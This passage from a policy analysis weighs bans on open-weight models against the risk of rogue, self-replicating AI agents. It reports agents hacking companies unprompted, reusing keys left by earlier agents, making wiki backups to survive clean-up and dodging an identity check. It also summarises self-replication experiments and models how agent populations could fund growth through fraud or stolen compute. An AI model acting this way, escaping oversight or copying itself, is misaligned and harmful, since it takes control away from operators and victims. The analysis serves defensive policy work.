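The closed models were also better at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in July. If open models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, open-weight models able to do what GPT-5.6 Sol did in July would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. The unreleased research model that did most of the Hugging Face attack may take longer to match. So the lack of serious incidents with open models before the autumn is roughly what we would expect whether or not openness is dangerous.

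The record is a poor guide to rented access as well, because of the test conditions. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. OpenAI estimates that its standard instructions and software for customers can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. An agent renting the model through a programming interface might not get the full reduction, because whoever builds the agent usually writes its instructions, but the model developer's filters and account checks would still apply.

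The incidents give some support to keeping weights private, because the owners could act once they knew. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and AISI needed an hour. Both had the logs, the machines and the authority to end the runs. That control helped very little with the German wiki, because owners can't use it until they know there is a reason to.

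None of these agents was fully persistent, either. They pursued test scores, and most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which would be odd for an agent trying to survive. The incidents show that agents can break into well-defended companies without being told to, but not whether an agent could then set itself up somewhere else and stay there.

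### Experiments with self-replication

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by a large group of experts, still considered key steps towards this to be beyond existing models. But by May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) had shown several models completing a full cycle of breaking into a machine, installing a working copy there and having the copy do the same to the next machine.

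Earlier work had tested the parts separately. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but it already had access to the target machine. RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year, covered getting resources, copying weights out, installing them and staying in place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded within ten tries more than half the time on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but it was not asked to carry out the whole sequence in one go. In AISI's tests, success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

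For the May paper, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a server, find the login details and install a complete copy of a model there, along with its loop software. The agent worked without human help. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The main comparison used one target, a made-up web shop with a single easy flaw. The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, each copied their own weights. Claude and GPT couldn't do that because customers never receive their weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model instead.

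| Model | Weights | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
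| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |

Air and colleagues leave out refusals and conclude that the best small Qwen model had caught up with GPT-5.4. With so few attempts, either model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%, so the match is approximate. Leaving out refusals makes sense for downloaded weights, since the user can train the refusals away. For rented access, the last column is closer to what an operator would face, although rewording the task often got around refusals too.

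The upward trend in success rates is clearer than the ranking of the models. Claude's rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of its attempts. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time on a single data-centre chip, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on high-end consumer hardware. All of these models predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

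Copying was often harder than hacking. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many runs failed when the agent handed the copying to a helper agent, which couldn't find the model files. Problems like this usually came from transfers timing out or the agent running out of working memory, and better loop software would probably fix some of them.

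Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts from a first-generation copy and 6% from a second-generation one, again excluding refusals. If an agent got one try at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from a single instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment. This shows that such a chain is possible outside a laboratory network, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

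The population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before it is taken down. If a fraction p of its attempts succeed, a copy therefore needs more than 1/p targets, which is just over three at a 33% success rate and about 17 at 6%. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so time would not be the main limit.

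Suitable targets would be harder to find on the real internet than in the experiment, where the researchers gave the agent each target's address. Each server in the experiment had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them, and chips powerful enough to run the model. Few servers that are open to the internet have such chips, and an agent would have to find them itself. Air and colleagues call this the likely main bottleneck. Owners of expensive chips might also notice unauthorized use sooner than most.

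The Hugging Face breach suggests that the experiment's weak defences are less of a limitation than they were in May, at least for the best closed models, which got through real defences. But the agents in that breach didn't install a model anywhere. The experiment showed copying under easy conditions and the breach showed hacking under hard ones, while an agent that spread on its own would need to do both repeatedly, on machines with the right hardware.

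An agent would also need a reason to copy itself. In the May experiments, the reason was an instruction. Air and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to copy themselves. In one, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents that gave it a motive, compared with 0.5% without the documents. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. Deliberate release is therefore the more worrying case for now, because the person releasing the agent supplies the motive, and it is also where downloadable weights help most.

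In some runs, an agent on a closed model worked out that the Qwen model on its machine was also publicly available on Hugging Face and, without being prompted, downloaded it from there instead of copying the local files. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A closed model that can't take its own weights along can still leave a working open-weight agent behind, and published weights mean it doesn't have to transfer the files itself.

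### Copying the personality instead of the weights

An agent can reappear on another machine without copying any weights. Its goal, instructions, memory and passwords are mostly text. A *personality self-replicator* copies these and the loop software to a new server, then connects to any model it can access. This isn't self-replication under the definition used here, because no weights are copied, but it could look much the same to anyone dealing with the agent.

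The biggest Qwen model in the May experiments took up about 119 gigabytes. An agent that copied only ten megabytes of instructions and notes would be about 12,000 times smaller, and its files would pass for ordinary traffic. It could also run on almost any cheap server, because it wouldn't need special chips, so the shortage of suitable targets that limits weight-copying agents would mostly disappear.

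In exchange, the agent depends on the developer of the closed model. The developer can easily stop copies that share an account, but could detect copies that use separate accounts, or keys stolen from other customers, only by their behaviour. Copying the agent's files also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the agent might resume its project on a different model that is worse at it or refuses to take part.

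Rough versions of this happened in several incidents in 2026. In the Hugging Face case, the agent that started the main message board passed a file of its research to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent took over, gave itself a similar name and went on to direct much of the work, according to Wijk and colleagues. In AISI's test, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. On the German wiki, agents made backup pages and named them to survive a clean-up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

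In the most striking example, on 19 July inside OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' runs had already ended. Nobody designed any of this as reproduction, and each case depended on a company continuing to launch new agents. Still, switching off an agent achieves less if later agents can use what it left behind.

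Outside a laboratory, other people's agents could serve as those new arrivals. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, notes that personal assistants already read email, chat messages and shared documents. If text in those places can cause one assistant to pass it on to others, he writes, you have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". In 2024, researchers built such a worm, a piece of text that spread between AI applications. A worm like this would need no account, server or money of its own, because the assistants' owners pay for everything.

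A ban on open weights would do little to stop a worm that spreads through assistants built on closed models. The developers of those models could filter out the worm's text centrally once somebody had identified it. Each assistant running on downloaded weights would depend on its owner to install a fix, much as home computers do with viruses.

If a personality self-replicator rents its model, open weights matter mainly after the developer has caught it. Without open models, it would have to find another closed supplier, and each new supplier could also close its accounts. If open models are available, it can move to one of many hosting companies or run its own copy of the weights. The replacement can be less capable than the original model, as long as it can keep the agent's files safe and its bills paid until the agent regains access to a better one. Some open-weight models already in circulation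 may be good enough for that.

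## Could a prohibition be made to work?

A ban could stop the release of better open-weight models, but it couldn't take back the existing ones that an agent might fall back on. Meyers and two co-authors asked in November whether anyone could implement such a ban. A government would have to define the models it covers, test them before release and enforce the ban against developers, hosts and users. It would also need some influence over laboratories abroad, which is the hardest part because the best open models are Chinese.

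### Choosing the models and testing them

Training compute is the easiest basis for a rule, and the Sanders–Casar bill uses it. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, without access to the model. But developers can add a lot of ability after that run at much lower cost, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) notes the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Flash. A law would therefore have to count later training too, even when a different company does it. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether each modified version a user publishes is a new model that needs its own test.

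A capability threshold avoids some of these problems, but which models it covers depends on the test the regulator picks. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated company networks. A rule blocking any model as capable as Opus 4.6 would therefore have covered GLM-5.2 if the regulator had tested it on the short tasks, but not on the simulated networks.

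Chance also affects the results. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build complete attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), a difference that chance could easily explain. If Mythos Preview's score were the legal limit, a rule requiring models to score clearly below it would have blocked GLM-5.3, while a rule blocking only models that score clearly above it would have allowed the release. Legislators therefore have to choose between these rules, and because nobody can undo a release, there is a good case for the stricter one.

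The tester would also have to try what a hostile user might try. AISI thinks its own results slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A proper test would include training the model further on harmful tasks, which takes time and computing power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights.

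Most existing tests also measure the wrong abilities for this purpose, or only some of the right ones. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. An agent that has to survive also needs to open accounts, earn money and install itself on new machines, and a model could be mediocre at hacking but good at all of these. The copying experiments by Air and colleagues are a first step towards a test of these abilities, though their targets were easy.

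### Developers, hosts and users

A ban would be easiest to enforce against developers, because few of them can train a frontier model and those few have offices, staff and bank accounts. Hosts would be the next easiest, since an American law could order Hugging Face to delete a model's page and forbid cloud companies from running the model for customers.

Deleting the page would do little about copies already downloaded, but the rule for cloud companies could matter a lot. The largest open models need data-centre chips, so many people rent them by the request instead of running them at home. Even AISI ran the Chinese models it tested on other companies' servers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that fail, and that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. Unlike a ban on publication, a hosting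 rule can cover models that are already public. An agent that a closed developer has just cut off would lose its most convenient alternative, at least in the countries that adopted the rule.

A ban is much harder to enforce against ordinary users, because nobody can see what is on a private disk without searching it. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, an essay from a software security company, compares controls on AI models with the old American controls on exporting strong encryption, which it says restrained only the people who least needed restraining and eventually collapsed. The warning is fair for weights that are already on thousands of computers, but less convincing for future models. A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, whereas recreating a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so the state has a small group of producers to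 regulate.

### What American export controls can reach

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to Corgea, the government lifted the controls about three weeks later and Fable came back for everyone.

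The legal basis was shaky. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export law traditionally covers things that move between countries, but a hosted model's weights stay on American servers and the customer gets only access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could have relied on the outputs instead, since users receive those. That theory fits the letter badly, because the letter named the models and no particular outputs. The essay suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items.

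The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic could turn the models off. Nobody could carry out a similar order for published weights. Export rules have not restricted published weights either. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 rule created a control category for certain closed model weights but excluded published ones. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission presumably removes the category for closed weights.

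Commerce could try to act earlier by writing a new rule that treats putting weights online as an export and requires a licence first. The rule would apply to American developers such as Amazon and Meta. An essay in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads the models, and would still do little about misuse inside the United States. The second objection is serious here because an American who wants to release a sovereign agent doesn't need to export anything.

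Free speech law may also limit such a licence. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In other cases where officials must approve speech in advance, American courts have required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. A regulator under such deadlines might have only weeks to finish tests that ought to include hostile retraining.

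Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate. The November rule adds restrictions on chips bound for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. These measures do nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out in November, but they may slow its successors.

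### Sanctions on Chinese developers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions goes further, since it concerns the act of publishing. MacCarthy describes the restrictions officials floated last summer as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Restrictions meant to punish copying rather than prevent danger could spare a laboratory that built a dangerous model without copying anyone.

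Sanctions could freeze a laboratory's American assets and stop American companies from paying it, supplying it or hosting its models. This would hurt a laboratory that sells access to its models abroad. But a free download involves no payment, and downloaded copies would still work. The law may also limit sanctions. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether it would protect downloads of model weights.

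Threatening sanctions is probably more useful than imposing them. Before it publishes a model, a developer with foreign customers has business to lose. Once the United States has sanctioned it, giving away the next model does it little further harm and may be the best way to keep users abroad. So a government that wanted to deter publication would have to say in advance which models would lead to sanctions, and not sanction developers that complied.

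### What European law requires

The European Union regulates open models without banning them. Its AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain duties, as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes. These mainly involve documenting the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are published.

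The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers after release and demand that they withdraw or recall a model, but a recall of published weights can remove only the official copies. The Act is therefore a way to make developers test open models, with penalties for those that do business in Europe. To turn it into a ban, the EU would have to require approval before release.

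### What China permits

Chinese developers can still publish strong models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but in August Webster noted that the open releases had continued.

The Chinese government seems to be preparing some limits. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met three big developers (Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai) about limiting foreigners' use of their strongest models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to an article that CNAS (2026) republished in part. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

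On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would prohibit or restrict, adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and EconoTimes describe how the draft would treat different ways of sharing AI, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists some of the prohibitions.

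| What would go abroad | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Access to a model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| A model containing restricted technology, for use on foreign machines | Covered |
| AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
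| AI technology for generating or altering malicious code | Prohibited |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

The Chinese draft exempts hosted access and covers models that foreigners could run themselves. This is almost the reverse of what Washington did in June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to hosted models and had no rule for published weights. For anyone worried about sovereign agents, the Chinese approach is closer to the right one.

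How much the draft would stop depends on points the press accounts leave open. The exemption for public technology protects models already released. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a new open release containing restricted technology would need a licence. But it isn't clear whether a general-purpose model that can write malware counts as technology for generating malicious code. If it does, the draft could prohibit the release of most future frontier models, but if the phrase covers only specialised hacking tools, the draft would hardly affect them. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3.

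CNAS saw a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. The ministry calls its proposed revision to export controls routine and says it isn't directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Public comments closed on 15 November, eleven days after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

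Beijing has reasons to keep publishing weights. Cheung and Wang say that open weights help offset China's shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. Publishing also takes advantage of the lack of any American legal tool for regulating published weights. But the ministry justified the draft partly by the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. This overlaps with the American worry about agents, and in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. A common threshold for withholding weights would be a sensible subject for the dialogue, though agreeing on one would not be easy because each side would have to trust the other's tests.

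A rule that keeps sensitive models inside China would also be weaker than one that keeps them inside a company. If dozens of Chinese firms received the weights, any of them could leak a copy.

### How far behind open models are

The newest general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

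The model didn't get worse in those 29 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then drops, so it will look shorter in an estimate made just after a major release than in one made just before. Earlier releases on the same scale started between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

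Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months when Kimi's weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months.

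Two estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags may be consistent, because they may count back from different dates. The US government's CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and four months before that is April. Epoch's newsletter of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) compares it with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which is also around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

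All these figures compare models that people outside the company could use or test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a regulator with access to those models would have more warning. Even so, a few months is too short to discover a dangerous ability in a closed model and then draft and pass a law before an open model catches up, so the threshold and the power to block a release would have to exist already.

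### Old weights and smaller successors

People often object that a ban comes too late because capable weights are already public, and this objection has become stronger in the last few months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that the developers had written but users had not yet received.

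GLM-5.3 can study each new repair and attack whoever has not yet installed it, so it will remain useful to attackers even after the flaws it learned about in training are repaired. Its usefulness will fall only if software makers deliver repairs much faster, or if defenders' own models find most of the flaws first.

A ban could still keep better models out of circulation. If the next generation is much better at surviving unattended, stopping its release is worthwhile even though anyone can already download GLM-5.3. If existing models can already survive unattended, a ban would mainly affect how much harm the surviving agents can do. The benefit of a ban therefore shrinks with each strong model released before it starts.

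The other common objection is that later, smaller models will reach the same threshold. Air and colleagues' experiments give this some support. The newer Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more reliably than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an earlier model that has more than four times as many parameters and needs far more expensive hardware. The comparison is rough, because the samples were small and the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time.

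A rule based on size or training compute would miss such models. One based on tested ability would cover them, but it would have to apply to more developers every year as the cost of reaching the threshold fell. A hosting rule would become less effective once people could run the models at home. This makes a permanent ban at a fixed threshold unrealistic, but it doesn't rule out a temporary one. If defences improve, the regulator can raise the threshold, so the ban only has to hold back each level of ability until it is less dangerous.

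### How long the delay would be

The length of the delay depends on the first developer the ban doesn't bind. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model was 84 days ahead of the best American one (177 minus 93). That gap gives a rough idea of what different bans would have achieved at the start of December.

| Who stops publishing | Next source of an equally strong open model | Likely delay |
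|---|---|---|
| American developers only | Moonshot, which has already published one | None |
| Chinese developers only | American developers | About three months |
| Both | A third country, a theft or an improved older model | Unknown, probably longer |

The three-month figure is based on the assumption that American open models keep improving as fast as the best closed models. The first row is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to act alone, because an American ban would reduce the number of strong open models without weakening the best of them.

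If both countries took part, the delay would last until the first of four events: a release elsewhere, a theft, an upgrade of an old model or a cheaper way to train a new one. Having several ways to fail shortens the delay considerably. Suppose each event would take four years on average, with a constant chance of happening at any time, independent of the others. The first would then happen after one year on average. Better security against theft would help, but even stopping theft entirely would raise the average only to 16 months.

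For a developer outside the ban that lacks computing power, the delay can be written as

D = log₂(R) ÷ (1/h + 1/g)

where R is how many times more computing power it needs than it has, h is the time in which better methods halve the requirement, and g is the time in which the developer's own computing power doubles. If it needs 64 times as much, methods halve the requirement every year and its computing power doubles every nine months, the delay is about 31 months. With no growth in its computing power, the delay would be six years. The factor of 64 and the halving time are invented. Nine months is Epoch's estimate of how quickly new AI computing capacity doubles worldwide.

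The formula shows why chip controls and a ban on publication work better together. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders estimate this shortage has left China roughly two years behind, a much longer lag than the one between published models. Distillation may explain part of the difference, since a developer can learn from a finished American model without repeating all the work behind it. If so, tighter chip controls would add little delay while American models remained available to copy.

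### Safeguards that survive modification

A ban would be less necessary if developers could publish models that lacked the dangerous abilities and couldn't easily regain them. Refusal training doesn't achieve this, because the abilities remain in the weights. This is true even of GLM-5.2, which CAISI found potentially harder to hijack or trick with prompts than other Chinese open models (NIST, 2026).

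Some researchers have trained models to resist further training on harmful material. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. Developers therefore can't rely on tests limited to the attacks they expected.

Filtering the training data has done better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about dangerous biology. They then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous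 information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, which most agents have.

These models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. AISI judged in July that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Filtering looks much less promising for persistent agents than for biology. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens can still be useful to nearly everyone, but the knowledge an agent needs to rent a server, install software and move files is also what makes it useful to a programmer. Hacking skill also doesn't come only from documents that a filter could remove. GLM-5.3 improved by practising, and Z.ai said that its hacking ability grew faster than expected during this later training. A regulator might reasonably approve an open model whose dangerous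 biological knowledge stayed missing after a serious attempt to restore it, but nobody has shown how to remove the ability to stay online so that it also stays missing.

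## Could persistent agents be held in check?

Nobody can yet publish a capable model that lacks the ability to stay online, so anyone who expects persistent agents has to ask whether their numbers could be limited. The agents' main weakness is that a capable model costs money for every hour it runs. An agent that rents its computing power has to keep paying or stop running, whereas an ordinary computer virus can stay on someone's laptop for years at no cost.

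### The cost of staying on

The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill five of them, and the model needs more memory for the text it is working on. In practice an operator would rent a server with eight. Prices vary widely between hosts and from month to month. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day. A small model such as Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself on a single chip in the experiments by Air and colleagues, would cost $72 a day to run at the same rate.

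Paying by the token is much cheaper than paying for a whole server, because the host spreads each server's cost over many customers. AISI estimated a price of $46 per 100 million tokens for GLM-5.2, so an agent that used that much in a day would pay about a twelfth of the price of its own server. It could save about as much by sharing a server with a dozen other agents, if the machine could keep up, but then a single takedown would remove all thirteen. The cheapest arrangement therefore leaves the agent dependent on a host that can close its account.

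### What an agent could earn

Qu and colleagues illustrate their paper with a hypothetical agent that earns $5 for designing a poster and spends 75 cents on running costs. A real agent they cite published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which is 10 cents a post and $29 a day. That would pay for a cheap hosted model but not for one rented chip. Other agents have completed freelance projects in animation, game development and architectural design, and on benchmarks some of this work brings in more than it costs. Staying profitable is harder because rates and platform rules change, and an agent that adjusts its strategy to last week's results may drop something that was working.

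An agent that only breaks even can keep running, but it can't pay for a second server to run a copy of itself. Dean Ball expects competition to push the price of lawful work down to the cost of the computing. If he is right, agents that earn their money lawfully won't be able to multiply, and any fast-growing population will depend on something other than lawful work.

Crime is the obvious way for rogue agents to earn money. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes asked whether agents outside human control could build up a large population, and found no decisive barrier. Their main revenue example was *business email compromise*, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets an employee to pay money into the wrong account. They estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions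 of dollars a year.

The FBI's figures make that look somewhat high but not absurd. Victims reported losing about $2.9 billion to this fraud in 2023, though many cases go unreported or happen in other countries. Five percent of the reported losses is $145 million, enough to run about 8,600 agents for a year at $46 a day each. The 5% share is harder to accept. The agents would have to take it from experienced gangs or find new victims, while companies got better at phoning the supplier before paying. Recent evidence on agents' ability to raise money is also mixed at best. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 could attack real companies but couldn't get enough money to buy a phone number.

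### When a population grows

The following example uses invented figures. A copy earns $5 an hour above its running costs, or $120 a day. Setting up a new copy costs $1,200, which covers deposits, accounts, perhaps a false identity, and some money to start on. The average number of successors that each copy founds is

R = (daily surplus × days survived) ÷ set-up cost

The population grows only if copies survive more than ten days on average. Copies that survive an average of 8 days start 0.8 successors each (120 × 8 ÷ 1,200), so the population dies out, while copies that survive 20 days start 2 each.

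If copies last 8 days on average, the population halves about every four weeks, so a thousand copies would take around nine months to fall to one. If they last 20 days, it doubles about every two weeks. Luck also matters a great deal at the start. If takedowns and new copies come at random at these average rates, a single 20-day copy and its descendants have an even chance of dying out on their own. With ten such copies, the chance that all their lines die out is only about one in a thousand. Catching the first few copies is therefore worth far more than catching the same number a year later.

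All this assumes that the copies pool their money. If each saves separately and loses its savings when somebody shuts it down, many will die with half the price of a successor in hand. With a constant daily risk of takedown and an average survival of T days, the number of successors becomes

R = 1 ÷ (e^(10/T) − 1)

where 10 is the number of days it takes to save $1,200. The 20-day copies then found 1.5 successors instead of 2, and the dividing line rises from 10 days to about 14. A common wallet avoids this loss, but it gives investigators a single target and links every copy that uses it.

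Different measures act on different parts of the formula. The table shows how some invented effects would change a population of 20-day copies that pool their money.

| Measure | What changes | Successors per copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.0 |
| Identity checks by hosts | Set-up cost rises from $1,200 to $1,800 | 1.3 |
| Payment controls | Daily surplus falls from $120 to $90 | 1.5 |
| Better detection | Average survival falls from 20 days to 12 | 1.2 |
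| All three | All of the above | 0.6 |

None of these measures stops the growth alone, but the three together do, because their effects multiply. In practice the effects are unlikely to multiply exactly, since a copy with a convincing false identity is probably also harder to detect. Still, this is the best argument for downstream control, because it means that mediocre measures at several points can be enough.

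### Stolen chips, crowded markets and lucky frauds

The example leaves out theft of computing power, which could change the result substantially. An agent running on hijacked chips pays no rent or deposit. If an attack cost $46 in tokens and one in three produced a working copy, a successor would cost $138, and a copy with a surplus of $120 a day would need to survive only a little over a day to fund one. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about one time in three against easy targets whose addresses the researchers had supplied, so the true cost would be higher, perhaps much higher. But costs would do little to limit an agent that can reliably steal computing power, and the useful controls against it are repaired software and quick detection.

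Crowded markets help defenders. In the example, growth stops once competition cuts a copy's surplus from $120 a day to $60, because a copy that lasts 20 days then earns just enough to pay for one successor. This could happen early, since at the profit margin in Qu and colleagues' illustration, a copy would have to sell 28 posters a day to clear $120, and a thousand copies would have to sell 28,000.

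Agents may also earn their money in large, infrequent amounts. The average loss in the email frauds reported to the FBI in 2023 was about $137,000, enough to set up 114 copies. If one copy in a hundred pulled off one such fraud before being shut down, and kept all the money, that alone would pay for more than one successor per copy. The number of copies could therefore grow even if defenders removed nearly every copy within days, because the few that succeeded would pay for the replacements.

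### Checking who rents the computers

Identity checks make it harder for a persistent agent to set itself up, provided they cover small customers. A rule designed to catch people training frontier models would apply to customers renting thousands of chips. A persistent agent needs between one and eight, and its successor can rent from another company under another name. The checks would also have to cover companies that sell access to models, because an agent that used one wouldn't need to rent any chips. Qu and colleagues mention one such service, OpenRouter, which accepts cryptocurrency.

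There is some evidence that such checks work. According to an assessment that Hetzscholdt published in September, with Claude credited as its author, models in the RepliBench tests failed mainly at identity verification and at building deployments that lasted. RepliBench dates from 2025 and models have improved a lot since, so these results are weak evidence of what models can do now. More recently, Mythos 5 had trouble with the phone number check, but it got around the check by switching providers.

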